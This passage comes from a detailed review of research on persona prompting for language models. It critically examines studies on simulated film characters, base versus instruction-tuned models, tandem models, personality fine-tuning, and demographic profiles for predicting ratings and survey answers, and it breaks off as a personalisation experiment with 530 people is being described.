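All six figures are below 50%, so the students tended to prefer the plain replies even when they knew who was speaking. In interviews they said that generic replies fit almost any conversation, while some of the other replies suited the character but not the question. Occhipinti and colleagues report a clear preference for replies that suited both the character and the question, but this finding is based on the interviews and a closer look at selected cases. The students preferred the scriptwriter's reply to all the others by a wide margin.

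One example is from *Good Will Hunting*. The biography describes a mathematical genius who works as a janitor in Boston and has to see a psychiatrist. In the scene, he recalls being in bed as a child when something was in his room, and the other speaker asks what it was. The plain baseline generated "I don't know. It just looks like a black couch. It's too bright." The model with the biography generated "I see a skeleton." In the script, he sees a small figure hovering over him.

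The line with the skeleton is better and closer to the script. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the skeleton to the psychiatrist in the biography, from which the model could have inferred mental distress. However, both models chose their words partly at random, so the plain baseline might also have produced a skeleton on another run.

### Whether a character stays recognisable

*When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) tested whether a line could only have come from one character, which readers' preferences don't show. It put film characters in conversation with unfamiliar partners. Harry, from *When Harry Met Sally*, might talk to Superman or a data analyst, perhaps about war instead of love.

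The study used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, one fine-tuned on PRODIGy's dialogues and the other only prompted. The prompt contained the topic, the conversation so far and five sentences of biography for each speaker. The model wrote both sides of each eight-turn conversation, producing 4,375 conversations in total.

The evaluation uses an existing task called author identification, in which a judge reads a conversation and picks the speaker's biography from three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The two wrong biographies are the ones most similar to the right one. The main judge was another copy of Llama, fine-tuned for this task on the film dialogues.

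Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether the lines also adapt to the partner by hiding the partner's biography, the partner's lines, or both from the judge. They reasoned that if this made the speaker harder to identify, the lines must depend on the partner. In the fine-tuned model's conversations, the judge identified 59.4% of speakers with everything visible and 51.5% with both the partner's biography and lines hidden. They conclude that the model adapts to both people but has trouble with unfamiliar partners.

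Their detailed results point to a different explanation. These are the judge's success rates, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar topics where both were tested:

| Who is talking | Fine-tuned, partner shown | Fine-tuned, partner hidden | Prompted, partner shown | Prompted, partner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters from one film | 82% | 58% | 88% | 73% |
| Characters from different films | 56% | 57% | 70% | 72% |
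| A film character and a newcomer | 41% | 45% | 65% | 73% |
| Two newcomers | 59% | 42% | 82% | 79% |

When the judge could not see the partner, film characters were just as recognisable next to a stranger from another film as next to their usual partner. The large gap appeared only when the judge could see the partner's biography, which may help because it can point to the character directly. In *12 Monkeys*, James Cole's biography mentions his feelings for his psychiatrist, Dr. Railly, and hers mentions a prisoner called James Cole, so a judge that sees one biography can pick out the other without reading any dialogue. The biography of a partner from another film offers no such clue.

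Cross-references can't fully explain why the partner's biography helped the judge, because it also helped with pairs of newcomers, ordinary people whom GPT-4o mini had invented separately. Still, the evidence that lines express the speaker's own profile is much stronger than the evidence that they adapt to the partner's. The judge did better than guessing in every row with the partner hidden.

Conversations between a film character and a newcomer scored low because the judge had trouble recognising the newcomer. In the fine-tuned model's conversations, the judge recognised the film character in 52% to 57% of cases, about as often as it recognised characters talking to someone from a different film. It recognised the newcomer in only 26% to 35%, which is around chance. Success rates were almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar topics, at 56.6% and 56.1% for the fine-tuned model and 73.7%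 and 73.5% for the prompted one.

### Copying the biography

The prompted model's characters were easier to identify than the fine-tuned model's, but Occhipinti and colleagues suspected that the prompted model was copying from the biographies. They counted how often a speaker used at least one rare word from their own biography. This happened in 40.7% of the prompted conversations, 5.2% of the fine-tuned ones, and 5.8% of the real film dialogues.

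In one example, a petroleum engineer talks to a glider pilot who values camaraderie. The prompted model's pilot says, "As a glider pilot, I can attest to the power of teamwork". The fine-tuned model's pilot complains that the plane has engine trouble, and the engineer offers to take a look. The fine-tuned version is more like a conversation between two people, but it contains a likely error, since most gliders have no engine.

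Recognisability is a poor goal on its own, since a character who recites their biography would get a perfect score. Human judges did much worse than Llama on conversations that offered less to copy from. In 360 assessments of film scripts and the fine-tuned model's output, they identified 50.9% of speakers when they had all the information about the partner and 35.1%, barely above guessing, when they had none. They said the lines could usually have fitted several biographies.

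### Instruction-tuned models and base models

The prompted pilot's manner may come from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that instruction-tuned models are poorly suited to imitating people because the personas they role-play are stereotyped and too alike. It recommends base models, which have had the original training on text but not the instruction tuning.

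Their argument starts from where the training text comes from. It has countless authors, so a base model has to allow for many possible speakers. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the next utterance and $z$ the hidden state of the speaker (personality, mood, beliefs and goals), then the way people continue the conversation is a mixture over speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

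A base model learns to approximate the probability of a reply given its context. In effect, it first picks a plausible speaker and then something that speaker might say. As the conversation reveals more about the speaker, fewer speakers remain plausible. Instruction tuning rewards a single consistent voice, so the speaker's personality no longer depends much on the context.

The formula also shows why a short profile leaves many details about the speaker undetermined. Thousands of people are 58-year-old nurses from Ireland, so two runs of a model with that profile can invent incompatible families that both fit it. Kang and colleagues advise adding each invented fact to the prompt if later answers have to agree with it.

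To test the argument, they used five collections of English conversations:

- discussions on Reddit
- two sets of real chats with AI assistants, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat
- MultiWOZ, in which people book restaurants and other services
- DialOp, in which people plan a trip

Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next message. The models ranged from 7 to 24 billion weights, and most came as a pair, before and after tuning. These are some of the Reddit results:

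| Model | Perplexity on people's messages | Perplexity on its own | MAUVE | Distinct messages out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 24B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned for reasoning | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

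MAUVE compares the set of generated messages with the set of human ones, and a score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. The last column estimates how many of the eight versions differ in meaning.

If a model's predictions matched the way people write, it would predict people's messages about as well as its own. After tuning, Qwen2.5's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well, is more than ten times as high on people's messages as on its own. The effect of tuning varies a great deal between developers, though, and it weakened the match with human writing much less in Mistral's model than in the two Qwen models.

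The base models differ from people in the opposite direction. Kang and colleagues describe these models' perplexities on their own messages and on people's as near parity, but Mistral's base model had 1.6 times as high a perplexity on its own messages as on people's for Reddit, and 2.5 times as high for WildChat. It probably writes more erratically than people do.

An example from DialOp resembles the glider pilot example. The traveller has a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the assistant opens by asking how they are. The real person playing the traveller replied that they were fine and thanked the assistant, and so did the base model playing the same role. The instruction-tuned model replied that it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Messages from instruction-tuned models contained an average of 2.8 to 6.6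 wishes, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

These experiments gave the models the earlier conversation and, in the two task-based collections, the user's goals, but no written demographic profile. The results are good evidence that tuning makes simulated people more uniform, but they don't directly test whether a tuned model stereotypes a person described in a profile, such as an Irish nurse.

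### Tandem models

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes drift off topic and can lose track of what the person wanted during a long conversation. Base models may also produce harmful text, which tuning is meant to reduce, and they inherit the imbalances in web text. It is hard to make either a base or a tuned model leave out what a poorly informed person wouldn't know, or attempt a problem the way a struggling student would.

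The proposed remedy for the drift is a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model chooses one. The instruction-tuned model isn't allowed to edit the messages, so its own style can't enter the text. In one variant, it plans what the person believes and wants, then scores the candidates. In the other, it takes the first candidate that meets every item on a checklist.

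Kang and colleagues tested whether this preserves the normal order of a conversation by labelling each MultiWOZ turn by its function, such as requesting, informing or thanking. They compared sequences of three turns with those in the human conversations, where a score of 0 means identical. Mistral's base model and Qwen3 working in tandem scored 0.280. Mistral's base model alone scored 0.330, its instruction-tuned version 0.346, and Qwen3 after tuning 0.389.

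The paper's summary overstates the results for tandem models by crediting them with the best accuracy and diversity overall. On Reddit, the same tandem had a MAUVE of 0.93 and 5.4 distinct messages, both lower than those of Mistral's base model alone. On MultiWOZ, adding the chooser raised Mistral's MAUVE from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered that of Qwen3's base model from 0.71 to 0.40. The method seems to help most in conversations with a goal to keep track of, but even there the effect depends on which model writes the messages.

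### Ten simulated concert-goers

Similarity between speakers is easiest to notice when one model writes the lines for a whole crowd. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a live chat to accompany a recorded performance by the South Korean group LOONA. One instruction-tuned model with 32 billion weights ran ten simulated fans, who could post every eight seconds. In one version, each fan had a profile with an age, a gender, a home city or country and a way of chatting, and seven of the profiles also named a favourite member. In the other version, the fans had only first names.

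Without profiles, the ten fans behaved alike. Each posted about 32 messages, the maximum, and in one session all ten wrote "orbits assemble" at once, copying an example in their instructions. With profiles, the averages ranged from 9 messages for the quietest fan to 32 for the most talkative, and the fans also differed in message length and in their use of capitals and emoji. Because the version without profiles was so repetitive, Kim and colleagues had raised its sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 to make it more random. At equal settings, the profiles would probably have made a bigger difference.

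Some wordings reduced posting more than others. A newcomer whose profile included "You type rarely" still posted 31 of 32 possible messages. A fan described as a quiet lurker who breaks her silence for one member posted only 9. Kim and colleagues infer that an identity restrains a model more than an instruction does. But the lurker's profile also included an instruction to say nothing most of the time. The two quietest fans may instead have posted less because each had a concrete cue for speaking, the appearance of a favourite on screen.

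Eleven K-pop fans, none of them followers of LOONA, watched the performance with both versions of the chat. They rated the version with profiles more natural, at 5.45 out of 7 against 4.00 (p = 0.045). The other nine measures, which covered engagement, emotion and the feeling of connection to the audience, did not differ significantly. Average engagement was 3.95 with profiles and 3.86 without.

Even the result for naturalness is uncertain. With ten measures, the chance that at least one would reach this level by luck is roughly one in three, and the higher temperature may have made the chat without profiles less natural. But eleven people are too few to rule out modest effects on the other measures. The interviews suggest why the extra variety might not matter much. Eight of the eleven participants could not clearly make out individual personalities, and one described following the general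 mood of the chat instead.

### Fine-tuning on personality

Prompted characters recite their profiles, so further training on how different people write might be a better approach. Krabbe and Shi (2026) tested this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* with two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) and Ministral (8 billion). They trained the models on about 582,000 examples labelled with Myers-Briggs types. Most were forum posts by people who had stated their type, and about 13% were everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled.

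Each model then played pairs of people with assigned personality types in three scenes: a discussion of who should lead a meeting, the planning of disaster relief, and a quarrel about masks in a supermarket. Three other language models read the 225 dialogues from each version and guessed the speakers' types. The table shows how often their combined guess was right, where tossing a coin would give 50%:

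| | Introvert or extravert | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, prompted | 60% | 62% | 82% | 76% |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 46% | 50% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 53% | 60% | 79% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 46% | 53% | 78% | 67% |

Fine-tuning made the personalities harder to recognise, and seven of the eight differences are statistically significant. A second version of each model, with twice as many trainable weights, also did no better than prompting.

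The raters disagreed too much for this to settle the question. Krabbe and Shi measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the usual rule, firm conclusions need at least 0.8 and tentative ones at least 0.667. Of 24 values, none reached 0.8 and only one reached 0.667. For sensing against intuition, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, barely better than chance. For example, one speaker remarks that six months earlier they wouldn't have believed everyone would have to wear masks. Two raters labelled this intuition because it is hypothetical, and the third labelled it sensing because it is about masks.

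The training data may have contributed to the poor results as much as the method did. The data came from forum posts rather than conversation, and Krabbe and Shi found a speaker who criticised someone sharply and then signed off with "Love you lots!" The evaluation may also have favoured prompting, because a prompted model may express "thinking" through the textbook signs of that type, which are the same signs a language model would use to classify it. People might not find those characters convincing, but none took part in the evaluation.

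### Which fields change the wording

A profile can change what someone talks about or how they say it. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) isolated the second effect by having a model rewrite existing messages to chatbots. The model had to keep the request the same but change the wording to suit an invented user. They created 743,010 users, each with a background (including age, country, occupation and education), a style (capitals, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations and typing errors) and a sample message.

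Removing any one attribute made a small difference, and the differences were similar in size. Together, the attributes visibly changed the rewritten message. No single attribute stands out as the one that alters wording, unlike in LMCue, where description and profession clearly helped more than age or religion.

The difference between the two results partly reflects how the experiments were designed. Vincent and colleagues gave LMCue one field at a time, whereas Doan and colleagues removed one field and kept the rest. Removing the emoji field loses little if a sample message is already full of emoji. Occupation also matters less in the rewriting task, because it mostly affects what people talk about and the model had to keep the content of the request unchanged.

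The model almost always followed the style field for emoji, but it followed the fields for capitals and punctuation only moderately well. Messages were longer for users who were supposed to write at length, but hardly shorter for users who were supposed to be brief.

A comparison of whole profiles shows how much depends on describing style explicitly. Doan and colleagues rewrote 800 messages with no profile and with three kinds of profile. A language model then judged whether each result had the intended user's style and kept the original request:

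| Profile | Words | Style adopted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| One-line description, no writing style | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Facts and a short account of writing style | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Full PersonaFactory profile | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The one-line description was barely better than no description. This is partly due to the test's design, since a model can't follow an emoji habit it doesn't know about. But a developer who writes only "a nurse from Ireland" has the same problem. The model may correctly guess what a nurse knows, but it has little information about how this nurse types.

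Listing the style as separate fields also worked better than describing it in a sentence or two of prose. The judge preferred the version written from fields in 60% of pairs and the version written from prose in 33%. This advantage seems to come from the extra detail in the fields, since the two forms did equally well on style when they had the same content and length. Even then, the separate fields preserved the request more often.

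Models can also easily overdo style fields. The rewritten messages contained greetings, slang and emoji several times as often as real users' messages do. Doan and colleagues recommend telling the model to use at most two such markers per message, which made the text more natural and kept most of the style. They did not apply this limit to the 1.24 million conversations they released.

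## Predicting people's judgements from their age, race, religion and other attributes

Datasets of human ratings often include details about the raters. For example, a dataset might contain several people's ratings of how toxic the same online comment is, along with each person's age, race and religion. Researchers can give a model one rater's profile and ask it to predict that person's rating. They can then compare the prediction with the person's actual rating, a check that isn't available for a line of generated dialogue.

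A profile can improve predictions of people's ratings only if the ratings depend on the attributes it lists. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regressions to estimate how strong that dependence is. Raters' attributes explained 10.6% of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings, 3.6% for sentiment, 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness. By comparison, people's attributes and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. The regressions left out interactions between attributes, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. When Hu and Collier added the attributes to prompts, the models' predictions improved only modestly.

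Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets. Adding a profile changed up to 80% of a model's predictions but raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, so a large change in predictions doesn't mean that the profile has improved them.

### Every combination of attributes

Most earlier studies tested one attribute at a time or all of them together. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of attributes on five tasks, 955 combinations in total. Four tasks ask for a rating on a five-point scale: the toxicity of online comments, the sentiment of texts about age, the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. In the fifth, the model reads a person's description of an event in their life and picks which of seven emotions they felt. The profile describes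 the writer of the text in that task and a reader in the other four.

The study used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Results were averaged over three wordings of each prompt.

For the four rating tasks, the measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares a model's errors with those it would make by chance. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of cases in which the person gave rating $i$ and the model predicted $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the share expected if someone shuffled the model's predictions at random among the cases. Then

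$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Because the error is squared, missing by four points counts sixteen times as much as missing by one. If a model's squared error averages 1.5, and would average 2 if its predictions were shuffled, kappa is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a model that always answered "not at all toxic" would be right for 52% of the toxicity ratings, yet its kappa would be 0. Without a profile, the five models matched the exact toxicity rating in only 21% to 30% of cases.

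Each cell below gives the scores with no profile, with the best combination of attributes, and with all attributes, in that order. A dash means no combination beat the no-profile score. The emotion scores are accuracies because emotions have no natural order.

| Task (number of attributes) | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (8) | 0.230 / 0.271 / 0.231 | 0.275 / 0.299 / 0.258 | 0.157 / 0.294 / 0.240 | 0.100 / – / 0.072 | 0.276 / 0.323 / 0.271 |
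| Sentiment (9) | 0.388 / – / 0.305 | 0.347 / 0.350 / 0.281 | 0.337 / 0.357 / 0.267 | 0.265 / 0.291 / 0.227 | 0.419 / – / 0.401 |
| Politeness (5) | 0.372 / 0.411 / 0.393 | 0.349 / – / 0.239 | 0.435 / – / 0.375 | 0.244 / – / 0.119 | 0.448 / – / 0.365 |
| Offensiveness (5) | 0.248 / – / 0.175 | 0.186 / – / 0.117 | 0.205 / 0.256 / 0.205 | 0.101 / – / 0.087 | 0.243 / 0.246 / 0.223 |
| Emotion (7) | 0.726 / – / 0.626 | 0.560 / 0.572 / 0.554 | 0.603 / 0.641 / 0.623 | 0.357 / – / 0.301 | 0.483 / 0.611 / 0.601 |

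Profiles helped most on toxicity, where four of the five models improved, but on politeness four of the five did best with no profile. The same kind of information could help one model and harm another. On emotion, age alone raised Mistral's accuracy from 0.483 to 0.611, while country alone lowered Gemma's from 0.726 to 0.474. Age was the best attribute for predicting emotion judgements, and the importance of religion to the rater was Gemma's best for toxicity, although age and religion were among the least useful fields for predicting film characters' lines.

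Profiles produced a statistically significant gain for four models in rating toxicity, two in rating sentiment, and one each in rating offensiveness and politeness. This roughly follows the order of the percentages that Hu and Collier found, so profiles may help more where ratings depend more on the rater. But the toxicity and sentiment tasks also had more attributes, and therefore more combinations from which to choose the best.

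### The wording of the question

When the prompt has no profile, the model rates the text, but when the prompt includes one, the model predicts how a person with certain attributes would rate it. Any difference in the scores could therefore come from the attributes or from the change in the question.

Mistral's large gain on emotion probably owes a lot to the wording of the question, not just the attributes. All seven attributes raised its accuracy by at least 7.9 percentage points, even the father's occupation. Nearly three quarters of the people in this dataset were aged 18 to 23, so their ages did little to distinguish them. The losses on politeness are similarly uniform. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.244 to between 0.101 and 0.137, whichever attribute the prompt contained. Asking how "a person" would rate the text, with no attributes, would have separated the effect of the wording from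 that of the attributes.

Adding an attribute to a profile may improve a model's predictions without helping it distinguish between individual raters. When Qwen predicted toxicity ratings, adding LGBTQ status raised the share it matched exactly from 21% to 39%. But 82% of the raters were heterosexual, so most of the profiles listed the same status. Adding the attribute probably made Qwen rate comments as less toxic in general, which brought its ratings closer to those of the many people who found the comments harmless.

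### Whether fewer attributes are better

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best. The full set was never the best choice, but it significantly improved Qwen on toxicity, from 0.157 to 0.240, and Gemma on politeness, from 0.372 to 0.393. These gains contradict their conclusion that the full set never helps.

The comparison also favours small sets by chance. Eight attributes make 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set. If all the sets were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of the 28 pairs would still usually score higher than the full set.

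A fairer comparison is between the full set and the average single attribute, because it doesn't involve choosing the best attribute after seeing the scores. In the published scores, the full set did better in 14 of the 25 pairings of model and task, worse in 10, and the same in one. On toxicity it did better for all five models. Qwen, for example, averaged 0.189 with one attribute and scored 0.240 with eight. On sentiment the full set did worse for all five models, so extra attributes seem to harm predictions there. Across the five tasks, a developer who picked one attribute at random would do about as well as one who used all eight.

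The significance tests only partly address the problem. Kamruzzaman and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data to check whether each set of attributes differed reliably from no profile. They did not test small sets against the full set, and they report no correction for the number of tests. Even if none of the 511 sets for sentiment made a difference, about 13 would appear to be significant improvements for each model. The published lists of the best sets mark only one such improvement for Qwen and one for DeepSeek, so both could easily be due to chance. Mistral's gain on offensiveness, from 0.243 to 0.246, is not significant. Another table in the paper gives Mistral's score without a profile as 0.284, which would mean that the profile lowered the score.

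The toxicity gains are more convincing because they are larger and the same attribute recurs. The paper lists the five best sets of two or more attributes for each model, and LGBTQ status is in all fifteen sets for Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

The decline in the best score at four or more attributes is also evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. Eight attributes make 70 sets of four but only 28 pairs, so luck alone would tend to give the best set of four a higher score than the best pair. But on toxicity, Mistral's best set of four scored 0.303, below its best pair at 0.323. The decline was much smaller for Qwen, from 0.294 with three attributes to 0.288 with four, and Llama's best set of four narrowly beat its best set of three. There were exceptions on other tasks too. DeepSeek's five best sets on sentiment all had five attributes, and Llama did best on emotion with four or five.

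Once a set contains the best attributes, enlarging it also means adding weaker ones. The decline may therefore occur because some attributes are useless, rather than because models handle long profiles poorly. Choosing the attributes on half of the texts and testing them on the other half would better estimate how much a small, well-chosen profile improves predictions.

### Predicting which attributes will help

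Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how much an attribute influences human ratings and how well a language model predicts those ratings when the prompt includes only that attribute. To measure influence, they trained a simple classifier to predict ratings from raters' attributes and calculated how much each attribute contributed. They then compared the ranking of attributes by influence with the ranking by model performance. The 25 correlations, one for each combination of model and task, ranged from −0.60 to 0.57.

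A second classifier also used the words of the text, so it could, for example, learn different weights for "threat" for female and male raters. Attributes that made this classifier more accurate tended to help Qwen on toxicity, with a correlation of 0.71. On offensiveness, the pattern reversed for four of the five models, with correlations of −0.7 or −0.8. But that task has only five attributes, so a change in one attribute's rank can alter the correlation considerably.

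To explain the reversal, Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose that an attribute's subgroups must also read words in compatible ways. For each attribute, they took the 200 words with the largest weights and correlated those weights between subgroups. On toxicity, the average correlation was 0.25 for race and 0.21 for LGBTQ status, which appears in many of the best sets. On sentiment, it was −0.63 for gender, meaning that words that pushed women's ratings one way tended to push men's the other way. They argue that no single prompt can satisfy subgroups that disagree like this.

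This argument is hard to accept, because each prompt names only one subgroup. Knowing the rater's gender should be especially useful if women and men react to words differently, since it adds nothing if they react identically.

The results don't fit the account well either. On sentiment, gender had the most opposed word weights but was the best single attribute for Gemma, Llama and Qwen. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that significantly helped any model, although its subgroups agreed less than those of age, which made results worse. Country and field of study had higher agreement than age on emotion, but gave worse results.

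The measure may also partly reflect the number of answers an attribute has. The classifier learns a general weight for each word and adjusts it for each subgroup. With only two subgroups, any difference between them tends to push the two adjustments in opposite directions. Gender, parenthood and Hispanic origin, which have two main answers, had negative values wherever they appeared.

### Changes inside the network

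Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked at which neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, were most active while a model produced its answer. For each text, they identified the ten most active neurons in every layer, with and without a profile, and calculated the share that appeared only with the profile.

On toxicity, attributes that activated more new neurons tended to give better predictions for Llama and Qwen, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. On emotion, the correlation was strongly negative for Gemma (−0.98) and Llama (−0.77). DeepSeek had the largest share of new neurons, around 70% to 80% on most tasks, but profiles almost never improved its predictions. The number of new neurons is therefore evidence that a profile has changed the model's internal activity, but not that the change is useful.

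These are correlations across five to nine attributes, and nobody tested whether switching the neurons off changed the predictions. DeepSeek may also be a special case, since training on another model's reasoning could have affected how it handles profiles.

### Whom a profile helps

An average over all raters can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested for this in 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the intimacy of tweets. The data contain 43,402 ratings by 971 people. Each profile gave one or two of the rater's gender, age, race and education. The question was worded the same with and without the profile, which avoids the wording problem in the previous experiment.

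They also compared whole distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. Let $P_k$ be the probability the model gives to the lowest $k$ ratings, and $Q_k$ the share of the group that chose them. The similarity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k - Q_k|.$$

Identical distributions have a similarity of 1, and shifting all the probability by one point on the scale lowers it by 0.25. In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Adding "man" to the prompt raised the similarity between Llama 70B's prediction and the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Adding "woman" raised the similarity to the women's ratings by less, from 0.64 to 0.67. The women were split between the two ends of the scale, but the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive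 at all".

Without a profile, the models matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Adding profiles improved the average for 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 instruction-tuned models.

With instruction-tuned models, profiles slightly improved predictions for White raters and men but worsened them for women, Asian raters and especially Black raters, for whom the score fell by 0.033. Most of the decline was in predictions of offensiveness, where a profile lowered the score by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one point in the wrong direction.

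The models seem to have exaggerated real differences between groups and invented others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but adding their profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but adding their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype that these groups take offence more easily.

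Profiles could also improve a score without conveying anything about the group. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Most profiles raised the ratings, which reduced this general error. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference from the average.

Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the unequal effects, because profiles helped base models with every group. But base models overestimated offensiveness without profiles, and profiles mostly lowered their ratings. Some of their gains could come from this general correction rather than from adjusting to each group's views, which makes the role of tuning less clear.

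The politeness results support the suspicion about wording in the earlier experiment. Both studies used the same source of politeness ratings, but here the average effect of a profile on instruction-tuned models was below 0.01, with none of the large losses that Kamruzzaman and colleagues found. The comparison isn't conclusive because the models and measures differ. For offensiveness, both studies found that profiles often make predictions worse.

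Using larger models probably won't solve the problem by itself. Among instruction-tuned models, size correlated at 0.85 with how well they matched people's ratings, but across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much a profile helped.

### Choosing attributes for survey prediction

Survey answers often vary with the respondent much more than ratings of a text do. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, used four surveys from the United States and Germany, each with 207 to 582 variables. Six models with 3 to 70 billion weights predicted each respondent's answers to 20 questions per survey. The profile contained five of the respondent's other answers, which could be about opinions and habits as well as age or income.

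They compared six ways of choosing those five answers. Two used the survey data to find the answers most closely related to the target question, one by simple correlation and the other with a machine-learning classifier. A third picked questions worded similarly to the target, and a fourth picked those that divided respondents most, regardless of the target. In the last two, the language model either chose the five or scored every question for importance.

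The two statistical methods predicted best, ahead of both methods that relied on the model's judgement. The models' choices were also unstable. When the smallest models repeatedly chose five questions for the same target, their most frequent choice appeared in only about 15% of runs, compared with about 57% for Llama 70B.

The finding that correlation works best seems to contradict Kamruzzaman and colleagues, who found that an attribute's influence on human ratings didn't predict its usefulness. The results may differ because their tasks had only five to nine attributes, most of them weakly related to the ratings, so the ranking among them may have been largely noise. A survey with hundreds of questions usually contains some that are strongly related to the target.

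Hu and Collier had found a similar pattern with questions from an American election survey. The better a regression could predict an answer from a person's profile, the better the language models predicted it. One of the best models captured 81% of the variation that the regression could explain. When the profile explained less than 10% of the variation, as is the case for most ratings of texts, even the best models made little use of it.

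All six methods in the survey study also scored better than using no profile, but the test made this fairly easy. Fröhling and colleagues compared the overall distribution of predicted answers with the real one, without checking whether the prediction for each person was right. Their distance measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible. Without a profile, the model receives the same prompt thousands of times and may give nearly the same answer each time. If respondents split evenly between yes and no, always predicting yes would give a distance of 0.56, while tossing a coin for each respondent would give a distance close to 0. Profiles can therefore improve the score just by making the answers vary.

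This may also be why profiles worked better on questions that divided people than on those where nearly everyone agreed. In the 2024 American survey, respondents split almost evenly on whether discrimination is the main cause of economic differences between Black and White Americans. But large majorities favoured sex education in schools, so variation introduced by profiles could easily make those predictions less accurate.

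Fröhling and colleagues always used five answers and did not test a random choice or the full set. Their results are evidence that choosing answers well matters, but they don't show whether two would have been enough or 50 would have been better. For a new question, Fröhling and colleagues suggest using data from an existing survey on a similar question to choose attributes. Hu and Collier recommend running a regression on a small sample of human answers to check whether the available attributes predict anything before paying for a large simulation.

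## Prompted user profiles against fine-tuning: an experiment with 530 people

A model that can predict people's opinions might also give them answers they like better, which is usually why developers supply a chatbot with its user's profile. The direct test is to adapt a model to one person and have that person compare it blind with other models. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *PRISM-X* with 530 people born in 52 countries. The participants liked a model with their profile in its prompt slightly less than a plain model, and preferred models fine-tuned on people's ratings to both.

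### The people and the models

All 530 had taken part in PRISM, a study in late 2023 in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies, giving about 45 ratings each. They also supplied demographic details and wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. When some of them returned in September 2025, 92% agreed that what they had written still represented their preferences, so out-of-date profiles are unlikely to explain the results.

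Each participant compared four models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta released in 2024:

- The plain model had no information about the participant.
- The prompted model had the participant's profile in its system prompt.
- The pooled model had further training on the ratings from PRISM, with no record of who gave which rating.
- The per-user model had further training on the same ratings, and also learned a vector for each person.

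Kirk and colleagues assigned four versions of the prompted model at random. Each version had either 8 billion or 70 billion weights. Its profile contained either demographic facts alone, such as age, gender and employment, or these facts plus the participant's own statement about AI behaviour and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. One sample summary describes a retired man who favours concise, factual answers and tends to reject verbose ones. Both fine-tuned models had 8 billion weights, and the plain model apparently did too.

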